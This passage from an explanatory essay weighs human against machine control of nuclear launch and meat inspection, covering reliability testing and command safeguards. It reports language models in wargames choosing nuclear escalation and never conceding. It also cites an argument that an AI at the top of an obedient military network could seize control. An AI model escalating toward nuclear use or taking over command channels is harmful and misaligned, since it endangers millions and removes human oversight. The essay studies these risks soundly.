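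No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but it is partly a result of the game's rules. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so a concession usually lost territory. A real president who gives way over an island may save millions of lives. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and newer models have since replaced all three.

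A much larger test gave less dramatic results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The whole test varied the countries and wordings and ran each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

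The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation. Two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, had the lowest and highest rates, respectively. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons more than 1.9% of the time.

Repetition accounts for some of the gap between 1.9% and Payne's 95%. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include one. The rest probably comes from rules that rewarded force, crises that built up over many turns, and differences between the models.

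Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When they asked each escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

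None of this predicts what a president would do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a related study, explicitly avoids claiming that its models behave like human leaders or states. The games also don't test warning software, which interprets sensor data rather than choosing a strategy. They are more useful for finding faults in an AI adviser. An officer who asks a model for advice could easily get a different recommendation by asking again or rewording the question.

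### How Perimeter worked

The best-known precedent for automatic launch is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. The Soviet Union built it so that it could retaliate even if an American first strike killed its leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system worked in five steps:

1. Someone switched it on.
2. Sensors watched for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
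3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.
5. That official could then order a launch.

On this account, only the transfer of authority in Perimeter was automatic, and a person was still involved in the launch, although the system's other name, Dead Hand, suggests a machine that fires by itself. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter "semi-autonomous", but they also use it as a precedent for fully automated systems.

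How automatic the system was in practice depends on how much choice the official had. He would have been cut off from his superiors, with a computer warning that his country was under nuclear attack. He was a real safeguard if he was free to wait and look for other evidence, but he added little if his orders were to launch in that situation.

Perimeter had one advantage over a system that launches on warning. It waited for explosions, so neither sunlight on clouds nor a training tape of incoming missiles could have set it off. It might also have made a Soviet leader more willing to ignore a doubtful warning, since he could count on retaliation if the warning proved true.

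But a single event could have met both of Perimeter's conditions. A nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether from an accident or a terrorist bomb, could have set off the sensors and destroyed the link to the leadership. The system would then have treated one explosion as a full American attack, and only the official in the bunker could have stopped a launch.

### Does America need a Dead Hand?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, and have since repeated the argument. They fear that new weapons could destroy the American command system before the President had time to respond. An enemy who believed this might risk a first strike. They write that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to prevent that.

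Very few scholars agree. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams are fairly optimistic about AI in other nuclear tasks, but they replied to this kind of proposal in 2021 that accountable people must make the moral decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp objected in their original 2024 War on the Rocks article that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that led Stanislav Petrov to doubt the Soviet satellite warning in 1983.

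Lowther and McGiffin are right that a deterrent is useless if nobody can order its use. They propose automating the response, but if the machine launches before enemy missiles land, a false warning can start a war. A machine that waits for explosions, as Perimeter did, avoids most false warnings but no longer needs to act within seconds. Missiles on submarines can be launched later, so a surviving officer could make the decision.

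US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan used that alternative, giving military commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. A commander with that authority might launch without good reason. Hays prefers to make the command system harder to destroy, with backup links and equipment that keeps working when parts of it fail.

The proposal would be more persuasive if AI made submarines easy to find, because an enemy could destroy their missiles before launch. Even then, faster retaliation would not make the warning more reliable.

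### Threats that nobody can take back

Perimeter was meant to deter an attack, but a government could also automate its weapons to deter others from responding to an attack of its own. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, ask what would happen if Russia invaded a NATO country and threatened a nuclear strike on anyone who came to that country's defence.

Normally such a threat is hard to believe. If NATO ignored it, the Russian president would have to choose between backing down and starting a nuclear war that could destroy Russia, and NATO knows that backing down would be the sensible choice. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a contest to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that only he can prevent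 a crash. An automated launch system would make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way, by taking the choice away from the leader who made it.

To test this idea, Schwartz and Horowitz described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 to people in Britain. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the next, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used them. In some cases Putin kept the decision to launch, while in others an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. Either way, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

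In the first two studies, each member of the public saw one of two kinds of nuclear threat, chosen at random. The researchers made the second study a harder test by removing a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In the third study, 117 members of Parliament saw both threats in random order. The table shows what changed when the threat was automated.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
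|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO acts | Up 12 percentage points | Up | No clear change (about 39% for both threats) |
| Willingness to back down | Up: 20% strongly opposed using missiles and aircraft, against 11% | No clear change | Up: support for using them fell by about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental strike | Up 13 points | Up | No clear change |

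Even without automation, an explicit nuclear threat changed public opinion. In the first study, 35% of the public thought a Russian nuclear strike was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after the explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%.

Oddly, automation made MPs more willing to back down without making them think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The effect was also small, at an average of 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale.

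The experiment probably overstates how well an automated threat would work, because participants knew that the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove that to its enemies, who might suspect a bluff or a hidden off switch. Answering a survey is also very different from deciding whether to defend an ally. The study is still worrying, because a leader who believes that an automated threat might work could decide to use one.

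### When the machine is wrong

An automated threat is convincing because nobody can stop the launch, but this also makes a false detection disastrous. Suppose the sensors wrongly report the forbidden act once every 100 years on average. If the machine launches on every report, the chance of an accidental nuclear strike is about 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. If an officer rejected nine out of ten false reports, the 30-year risk would fall to about 3%.

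One error in 100 years is an optimistic assumption for the Estonian scenario. Perimeter's trigger was a nuclear explosion, which is hard to mistake for anything else. The hypothetical Russian system would react to missiles and strike aircraft, and there could be many of both in the air during a war in Estonia. Even a NATO training flight might look like the start of an attack.

Putin could reduce the danger by keeping a secret way to cancel the launch. But if NATO found out about it, NATO would know he could still back down, and the automation would have gained him nothing. If he really gave up control, he could do nothing about a mistake. In 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Prices later recovered, but a city destroyed by a nuclear weapon would not.

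## Why keep people if the machine is more accurate?

A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people could still be more dangerous. Every copy of it could fail in the same way at once, it would carry out a wrongful order as efficiently as a lawful one, and there might be nobody to hold responsible for the result. These are good reasons to keep people at certain points in food inspection and nuclear launch, but few of them require a person to approve every step.

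Assume from here on that the machine makes fewer errors on average than the people it would replace.

### Mistakes that people don't share

A machine with a better average can still fail on cases that people get right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 416 people's answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. An AI model got 65.3% right and panels of three people got 62.5%. On 12.7% of all questions, the panels were right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always knew whether to believe the AI or the panel would have scored 78%.

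When a person and a machine disagree, it is hard to know which to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the two answers, and even the best rules did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

People add less as the machine's lead in accuracy grows, and someone who overrules a much more accurate machine will usually be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI got 68.9% of questions right and people got 49.9%. Combining them gained only 0.4 percentage points. On just 8.9% of questions, people were right and the AI was wrong. These figures imply that when only one of them was right, it was the person about a quarter of the time, compared with 45% in the study by Shi and colleagues.

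Meat plants and nuclear forces can use both a person and a machine, combining their judgments as they would the readings from two sensors. A plant can pull a carcass if either the inspector or the camera flags it, and a nuclear force can require the officer and the machine to agree before a launch.

Both rules work best if the person judges without seeing the machine's answer. In one comparison by Shi and colleagues, people working alone correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that the AI had missed. People who first saw an AI's suggested answers answered only 20.6% of them correctly.

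### A thousand inspectors or one program

Suppose a new disease leaves a faint mark on carcasses, and 1,000 plants each have one inspector. Each inspector has a 1% chance of not recognising the mark, independently of the others. The plants then replace their inspectors with a single program that they all run, which also has a 1% chance of being unable to detect the mark.

| | 1,000 inspectors | One program at 1,000 plants |
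|---|---|---|
| Average number of plants that miss the disease | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that more than 25 plants miss it | Less than 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that every plant misses it | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

With inspectors, about 990 plants would report the disease, and officials might wonder why the other ten had not. If the program could not detect the disease, no plant would report a case, and officials would see the same results as if the nation's animals were healthy.

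If every missed carcass did the same harm, the two arrangements would be equally bad on average. The shared fault is worse when harm grows faster than the number of misses, for example if officials could contain the disease at ten plants but not at a thousand. But one update could correct the program everywhere, whereas the ten inspectors would have to be identified before they could be retrained.

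Real inspectors are also less independent than this calculation assumes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people make many of the same mistakes because they share a culture, biases and sources of information. They write mainly about hiring, but their objection applies here too. At Minot, every crew believed that the missiles were unarmed. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that one person's mistake on a distorted image was a better guide to another person's answer than to any model's.

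Hedden and Raghavan add that a single system can pool the judgements of many different models. In their simulated job markets, a pooled system chose better candidates than separate models did.

Pooling models' answers helps less if the models share their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

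Those were language models answering written questions, but different AI models can make the same mistakes with images too. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked four models from three companies to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated ones. On average, the models caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest image generator. People caught 48.5%, which was no better than guessing, so they would have been a poor backup.

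A thousand inspectors are therefore less varied than the calculation suggests, but a thousand copies of one program have no variety at all.

Adding people to nuclear launch decisions can increase the danger. If each of 1,000 officers could launch a missile alone, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 63%. A single machine with the same error rate would be far safer. But if three officers had to agree and made their mistakes independently, the chance of a mistaken launch would be one in a billion.

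That benefit would shrink if all three relied on the same AI. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn that shared models reduce the differences in thinking that let people notice what a model has missed.

### Who could refuse?

A machine that works perfectly can still follow a terrible order. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that human armies have some protection against this. Soldiers obey almost all orders, but they can question one, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is clearly unlawful. If machines that always obey replaced them, whoever controlled the top of the network would control everything below it, whether that was a hacker, an official staging a coup, or the AI itself.

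Torges describes three kinds of safeguard that nuclear-armed states developed for a similar problem:

- **Integrity of command:** the forces act only on genuine orders, which they verify with codes.
- **Containment:** no single commander or computer can reach too much of the force, and its parts don't all share one weakness.
- **Soundness of command:** someone can stop a genuine but terrible order, either because a second party must approve it or because people further down may refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

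Machines can check codes, and engineers can keep them on separate networks. Commanders have good reason to want both safeguards, since they protect commanders' own control. Torges expects commanders to resist the third safeguard, soundness of command, because it limits what they can do. It is also the weakest of the three at the top of the American system, where codes prove that an order came from the President but he needs nobody's agreement to give it.

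The value of refusal depends on where a person stands in the chain. Suppose that an unlawful order has to pass through ten people in turn, and that each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that somebody stops it is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = about 89%

If the order instead goes to ten missile crews at once, no launch is prevented entirely unless all ten refuse, which has about a one in ten million chance of happening. The crews also receive only a coded message, not the evidence behind it, so they would struggle to recognise a false warning. The few officers through whom every order passes are a much better safeguard.

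But people can refuse valid orders too. If each of the ten people in the chain had a 2% chance of refusing, they would block 18% of valid orders, which is a serious weakness in a deterrent. People can also obey when they should refuse, and the cheating at Malmstrom showed that launch officers can be dishonest.

People can't be relied on to refuse an unlawful order to launch nuclear weapons, but some might, and a machine that always obeys would not. Engineers could program a machine to reject unlawful orders, though anyone who gained control of the program might remove that rule. Requiring a second official to approve a launch would be a stronger check, and it would work whether people or machines carried out the order.

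Passing bad meat also takes cooperation. A plant worker, an inspector and sometimes a veterinarian must all let a carcass through, and any of them can object. If an objection is wrong, the plant loses some meat or an hour's production, a small enough loss that the law can give inspectors broad powers.

A bribed or frightened inspector can let bad meat through at one plant, while someone who secretly raised a shared program's threshold could do so at every plant. Plants might also learn what the program overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan discuss how a single evaluator can be easier to game than several, because everyone has the same target. But a person's objection helps only if someone acts on it, and at Boar's Head the violations that inspectors recorded went unresolved.

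### Who answers for a mistake?

A person who answers for a decision must explain it to someone entitled to ask, and accept the consequences if the explanation isn't good enough. That is fair only if the person could have decided otherwise. A machine can record how it reached a result, but punishing it makes little sense. According to Shanahan, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

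Keeping a person in the loop doesn't ensure that the right person is held responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on an operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a critical tank, and the reading the operators relied on was wrong. Newspapers reported that human error was the main cause.

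Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes but criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so the pilot alone is blamed when the handover goes wrong.

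Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in six known accidents, and investigators held the manufacturer responsible. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that months of inquiry took place before the accidents became widely known.

An inspector who has a third of a second to check each chicken could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a faulty camera. So could an officer who approves a machine's warning under pressure. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to authorise an attack that a computer recommends with a confidence of 0.94, and whose legal adviser has thirty seconds. The commander would be formally responsible for the attack but could check almost nothing before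 authorising it.

Responsibility could instead rest with whoever authorises the system. That official can spend months studying test results, choose the threshold and refuse approval, which is more control than a person watching the line has. This could work well in meat inspection, where a named USDA official could approve a camera, publish the miss rate the agency accepted, and answer to Congress if people fell ill. Without a named official, the many programmers, managers and regulators who each contributed a little could all escape blame.

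It would work less well for nuclear launch. The official would be deciding in advance about a crisis that nobody had seen, and after a mistaken nuclear war there might be no court or Congress left to question the official. The same problem weakens the accountability argument for a human President, because later punishment may be a very weak threat.

Officials would therefore have to justify a nuclear system before it could do any harm. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls for independent audits and for nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI.

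### Whose decision is it?

In *Glickman*, it mattered that government inspectors answer to the public and plant employees answer to the plant. That distinction applies to machines as well as people. If the government owned a camera and the plant could not change its threshold, the camera might be more independent than an inspector who works beside the same managers every day. A camera that the plant bought, maintained and tested would be much less independent.

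Independence is therefore a reason for public control of the software and for keeping officials in the plant to make sure nobody has tampered with the camera, but it doesn't require a person to look at every carcass.

Citizens could accept that a machine judges better than people do and still refuse to let it decide to launch nuclear weapons and kill millions of people in their name. Shanahan expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security tasks, but insists that the decision to launch remain a human responsibility. Kimball describes a growing international consensus on this point, though agreement among governments and experts doesn't show what the public thinks.

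Insisting on a human decision could lead to more deaths. Suppose a President would wrongly launch in one false alarm out of 1,000, and a machine in one out of 10,000. Keeping the decision with the President would then make a wrongful launch ten times as likely in each false alarm. People in the target country, who have no vote on who decides, might well prefer the machine.

The President can keep the launch decision and still benefit from the machine's accuracy. If the President alone could order a launch and the machine could only block it, a mistaken launch would require both to be wrong. If their errors were independent, one in ten million false alarms would lead to a mistaken launch, far fewer than with either alone. The drawback is that the machine might also block a valid order.

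Consent is a smaller obstacle in meat inspection. Congress could allow cameras to pass carcasses and change its mind after an outbreak.

### Which arguments survive better machines?

The argument that people and machines make different errors is the only one that clearly weakens as machines improve. Greater accuracy does not prevent wrongful orders, and a more capable machine would carry them out more effectively.

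| Argument for people | As machines improve | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Different errors | Weakens | A separate human judgement, while people still catch enough of the machine's mistakes |
| Shared faults | Faults become rarer but can still affect every copy | People who check samples and compare results |
| Refusal | Does not weaken | A veto at points through which every order must pass |
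| Accountability | Does not weaken | A named person with real control, who may be the one authorising the system |
| Independence | Does not weaken | Public control of the software and officials in the plant |
| Consent | Does not weaken, though citizens may change their minds | A human decision on nuclear use |

In the nuclear launch chain, the arguments from refusal and consent justify human vetoes at the President's decision and at the few posts that every order must pass through, but they don't require a person to approve each sensor reading. In meat inspection, none of the six arguments requires a person to approve every carcass, although American law does.

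Samples could reveal a shared fault quickly, because it would be present at every plant. Suppose the new disease marked one carcass in 10,000 and the program could not detect it. If 1,000 inspectors each examined 100 carcasses a day that the program had passed, together they would see about ten cases a day. They would have to recognise the mark, and somebody would have to compare their reports, since most inspectors would see a case only once every few months.

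## How much testing would show that a machine is safe enough?

A machine that completes 3,000 realistic trials without failing probably fails less than once in 1,000 trials. A fast chicken line provides that many trials in 15 minutes, but a nuclear warning system that faces one serious alarm a year would need 3,000 years. Testing is therefore enough to answer most questions about a slaughterhouse camera, but not to show that a machine would almost never launch missiles by mistake. Warhead designers faced a similar problem with accidental explosions and dealt with it mainly through design.

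### The rule of three

Suppose that a machine fails on each trial with probability *p*, and that one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even a bad machine can get lucky, so testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

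*p* = about 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* trials without a failure, statisticians can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that a machine's failure rate is below 3/*n*, because a machine with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 12,000 chickens an hour | Time at one serious nuclear alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
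| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 minutes | 3,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250 hours | 3 million years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 29 years without a break | 3 billion years |

One failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. If the developers fix the fault, they have a new machine, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount.

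The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. Neither is easy to ensure on a slaughter line, where experts disagree about which carcasses are dirty.

A test run without failures is weak evidence about how a program will perform in the distant future. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

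### Where testing runs out

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether software is reliable enough for lives to depend on it. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

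Testing can still take far too long when developers fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. One program that Butler and Finelli examined failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Progress slows because testing finds the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which almost 12 times as much testing time less than quadrupled the average time between failures. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

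Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

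Testing can't justify the assumption of independence either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Testers could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that they fail independently. But the voting system would fail hundreds of times more often than the testers believed.

A developer's good record is only weak evidence that its next system will be safe enough. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded in ten out of ten attempts has about an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of failure is far too high for a system that must almost never fail.

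Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it absurd to claim that the same limit applies to all systems, because the limit depends on how much evidence each system can produce. Slaughterhouses produce a great deal of evidence.

### What a slaughterhouse can show in a week

The Danish camera missed about two-thirds of contaminated carcasses, so nobody expects a camera to get through 3,000 of them without a miss. The practical standard is how well inspectors do now, and Alban and colleagues expect regulators to want evidence that a camera's results "meet or exceed" the inspectors' accuracy and reliability.

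A non-inferiority test, which is common in drug trials, can provide that evidence. Before the test, the regulator sets a margin, which is how much worse than the inspectors a camera could be and still be acceptable. The camera and the inspectors then judge the same carcasses, and statisticians calculate a 95% interval for the difference between them. The camera passes only if the whole interval lies above the margin.

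An ordinary test for a difference would be much too lenient. A small trial can miss a real difference, so a developer could get a poor camera approved by testing it on very few birds. In a non-inferiority test, the camera would fail such a trial because the confidence interval would be too wide to rule out unacceptably worse performance.

Suppose that inspectors find 80% of faulty chickens, the camera is exactly as good, and the margin is five percentage points. To have a 90% chance of passing, the camera needs a trial with this many faulty birds:

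(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.05² = about 1,340

The 1.96 limits the risk of approving a camera that is worse than the margin to 2.5%, and the 1.28 gives a good camera a 90% chance of approval. The middle term measures how much the two scores can vary by chance if the camera and the inspectors make their errors independently. If one bird in 1,000 is faulty, a plant that handles 12,000 birds an hour for 16 hours a day will process about 1,340 faulty birds in a week. A margin of two points would require about 8,400 faulty birds, or just over six weeks of testing.

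Testing still requires somebody to know which birds are faulty. Veterinarians can plant birds with known faults or examine a sample slowly off the line. Otherwise, researchers need latent class modelling, the method used for the Danish estimates.

The regulator also has to test for false alarms, because a camera that flagged every carcass would pass a test that counted only misses. In the Danish results, even if the camera's sensitivity is at the bottom of its interval (27.6%) and the inspectors' is at the top of theirs (28.9%), the camera is only 1.3 points worse, so it would pass if the regulator allowed a two-point margin. The same worst-case comparison for specificity puts the camera 3.9 points behind, so we can't tell from the published intervals whether it would pass on false alarms.

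Passing the test shows only that a camera is about as good as the inspectors, who found 22% of the soiled carcasses in the Danish study. Standards can also slip if each new camera is compared only with the one before it. Five approvals in a row, each with a two-point margin, could leave inspection ten points worse. Comparing every new camera with the original standard avoids this.

Testing a camera on the production line takes too long for rare diseases. If a disease affects one chicken in a million, the plant in the example will see a case about every five days. By the rule of three, showing that a camera misses fewer than one case in 100 takes 300 cases without a miss, which is more than four years of production. Developers would have to collect carcasses or images from many plants, or from countries where the disease is common. Such collections tend to contain the clearest cases, so a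 camera may do better on them than on the line. Developers would also need a trial on ordinary flocks to measure how many healthy birds the camera flags.

Results from one plant may not hold at another. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can reliably predict how often a program will fail in one environment from tests in a different one. According to *Automated Detection* (2026), the Danish camera system is at the country's largest abattoir, which may have little in common with a small plant. Seasons matter too, since animals may arrive wetter and muddier in winter. Results from a camera that inspects pigs are almost useless for predicting how well one would inspect chickens.

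An average can hide all this. A camera that finds 90% of faults at nine plants and 30% at a tenth will average 84%, so a regulator needs separate results for each species and plant in each season. At a large chicken plant, that might mean a week of testing four times a year, while testing at a small plant might take months to include enough faulty birds. Developers can test an updated program on stored images within hours, but old images won't reveal problems caused by a new lamp or a moved camera.

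### Three million years without a false launch

Suppose a government wanted to show that an automated launch system would fire by mistake less than once in a million years. By the rule of three, it would have to watch the system for about three million years without a false launch. Connecting 10,000 copies to the same satellites and radars wouldn't speed this up, because they would all receive the same data, and a single odd reading could make them all fire by mistake.

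If testers counted events instead, a program would need nearly 1,200 years to collect three million at the 1979–80 rate of about seven warning conferences a day, and almost all of them would be easy cases. Even then, the test would cover only false alarms, because there are no real attacks to test the program on.

Human control hasn't been shown to be safe enough by this standard either. The United States and its rivals have gone about 66 years since the Greenland radar alarm of 1960 without a launch on a false warning. That record rules out only an average rate higher than about one mistaken launch every 22 years. It is weak evidence that human judgement is safe, and it gives no reason to think a machine would be safer.

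Butler and Finelli allow one exception to their argument. If a system receives only one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing that would otherwise take over a million years takes 16 days. Nuclear warning looks like such a system, because serious alarms are rare and computers are fast. At ten tests a second, a computer could run three million simulated alarms in less than four days.

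Simulated alarms may not resemble real ones. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, they accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but added that this leaves doubt about the simulator and about whatever decides which answers are correct. A designer in 1960 who had not thought of the moon would have left it out of three million simulations, and the program could have passed them all but failed the first time the moon rose over Greenland.

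Simulation can also train a program to make mistakes, because a program trained on simulated attacks learns to classify realistic test data as an attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the test data of November 1979 for a real attack. Realistic test data match what the sensors would report in an attack, so no one could tell the difference without other information. Lin is right about an AI that receives its data from the computer running the test, but one with direct sensor feeds might have rejected the test data.

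Statistical testing has another weakness in war, because an enemy doesn't choose inputs at random. A program that fails on one input in a million will do very well in a random test, but an enemy who finds that input can use it every time. The Federation of American Scientists policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* therefore recommends simulated attacks on the AI and its operators, as well as tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests can reveal faults, but they can't show how many remain.

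Testing is more useful for narrower jobs. Lin considers AI less risky when people can check its output against known facts, when the rest of the system works without it, and when an independent safeguard can limit the damage. Detecting a rocket's heat meets the first condition because analysts can later establish whether a rocket took off, but judging what another government intends does not meet it.

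### How a warhead meets a one-in-a-billion limit

American nuclear weapons have to meet numerical safety limits that nobody could verify by waiting for accidents. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, laid them down in 1968. Before that, agencies disagreed about whether a stated risk applied to one weapon or all of them, to a year or a lifetime, and whether it assumed that an accident had already happened. The Department of Defense now states the limits as follows:

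| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear detonation | When the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage, transport and operation | 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime | Before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals |
| A credible accident or other abnormal event, such as a plane crash, fire or lightning strike | 1 in a million per event | Before the weapon receives its enabling signals |
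| The weapon's ordinary explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million per event | Whenever this happens |

A nuclear detonation here means a release of nuclear energy greater than that from exploding four pounds of TNT. The limits apply to accidents involving the weapon. They do not cover a case in which a President believes a false warning and a crew then correctly sends the signals.

In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. One had four safety devices, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them. A single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Multiplying the failure rates of the four devices would have given a tiny probability that all of them would fail, but one crash defeated three of them together.

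Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs many non-nuclear warhead parts, explains that there were too few accidents to calculate a failure rate. Sandia's safety engineers therefore studied how parts behave in fires and crashes. They found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts could force switches shut. They filled a "burned board room" with the results to persuade managers and visiting officials.

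The engineers then based their designs on four principles:

- **Isolation:** a barrier keeps electricity, including lightning, away from the parts that set off the weapon.
- **Incompatibility:** a switch in the barrier, known as a strong link, opens only for a complex pattern of pulses that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A wrong pattern locks it.
- **Inoperability:** an essential part, known as a weak link, fails early in a fire, before the heat can breach the barrier. The weapon is then dead.
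- **Independence:** each weapon typically has two different strong links, so that a flaw in one does not defeat the other.

Very low failure rates are practical to test for if a weapon's safety systems fail independently. Two independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents will both fail once in a million, and three will all fail once in a billion. By the rule of three, engineers could support the figure for each system with about 3,000 tests without a failure, whereas testing the whole weapon to one in a million would take three million.

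The multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently, and Weaver acknowledges that this is harder to ensure in more complex designs. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore partly an engineering judgement, which the laboratories support with computer models and physical tests. In 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended these principles, only half the weapons in the stockpile incorporated them.

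### Would the same principles work for AI?

Isolation would carry over best. Engineers can keep a warning program on a computer with no connection to the launch system, so that even a wildly wrong answer only appears on a screen. In a slaughterhouse, they can let a camera system divert carcasses but give it no means to stamp them as fit to eat.

Designers can build incompatibility into the system around a learned model, for example by requiring a launch code that only people hold and no program can generate. They can't build it into the model itself, which has nothing like a strong link because it produces an answer for any data it receives, including sunlight on clouds.

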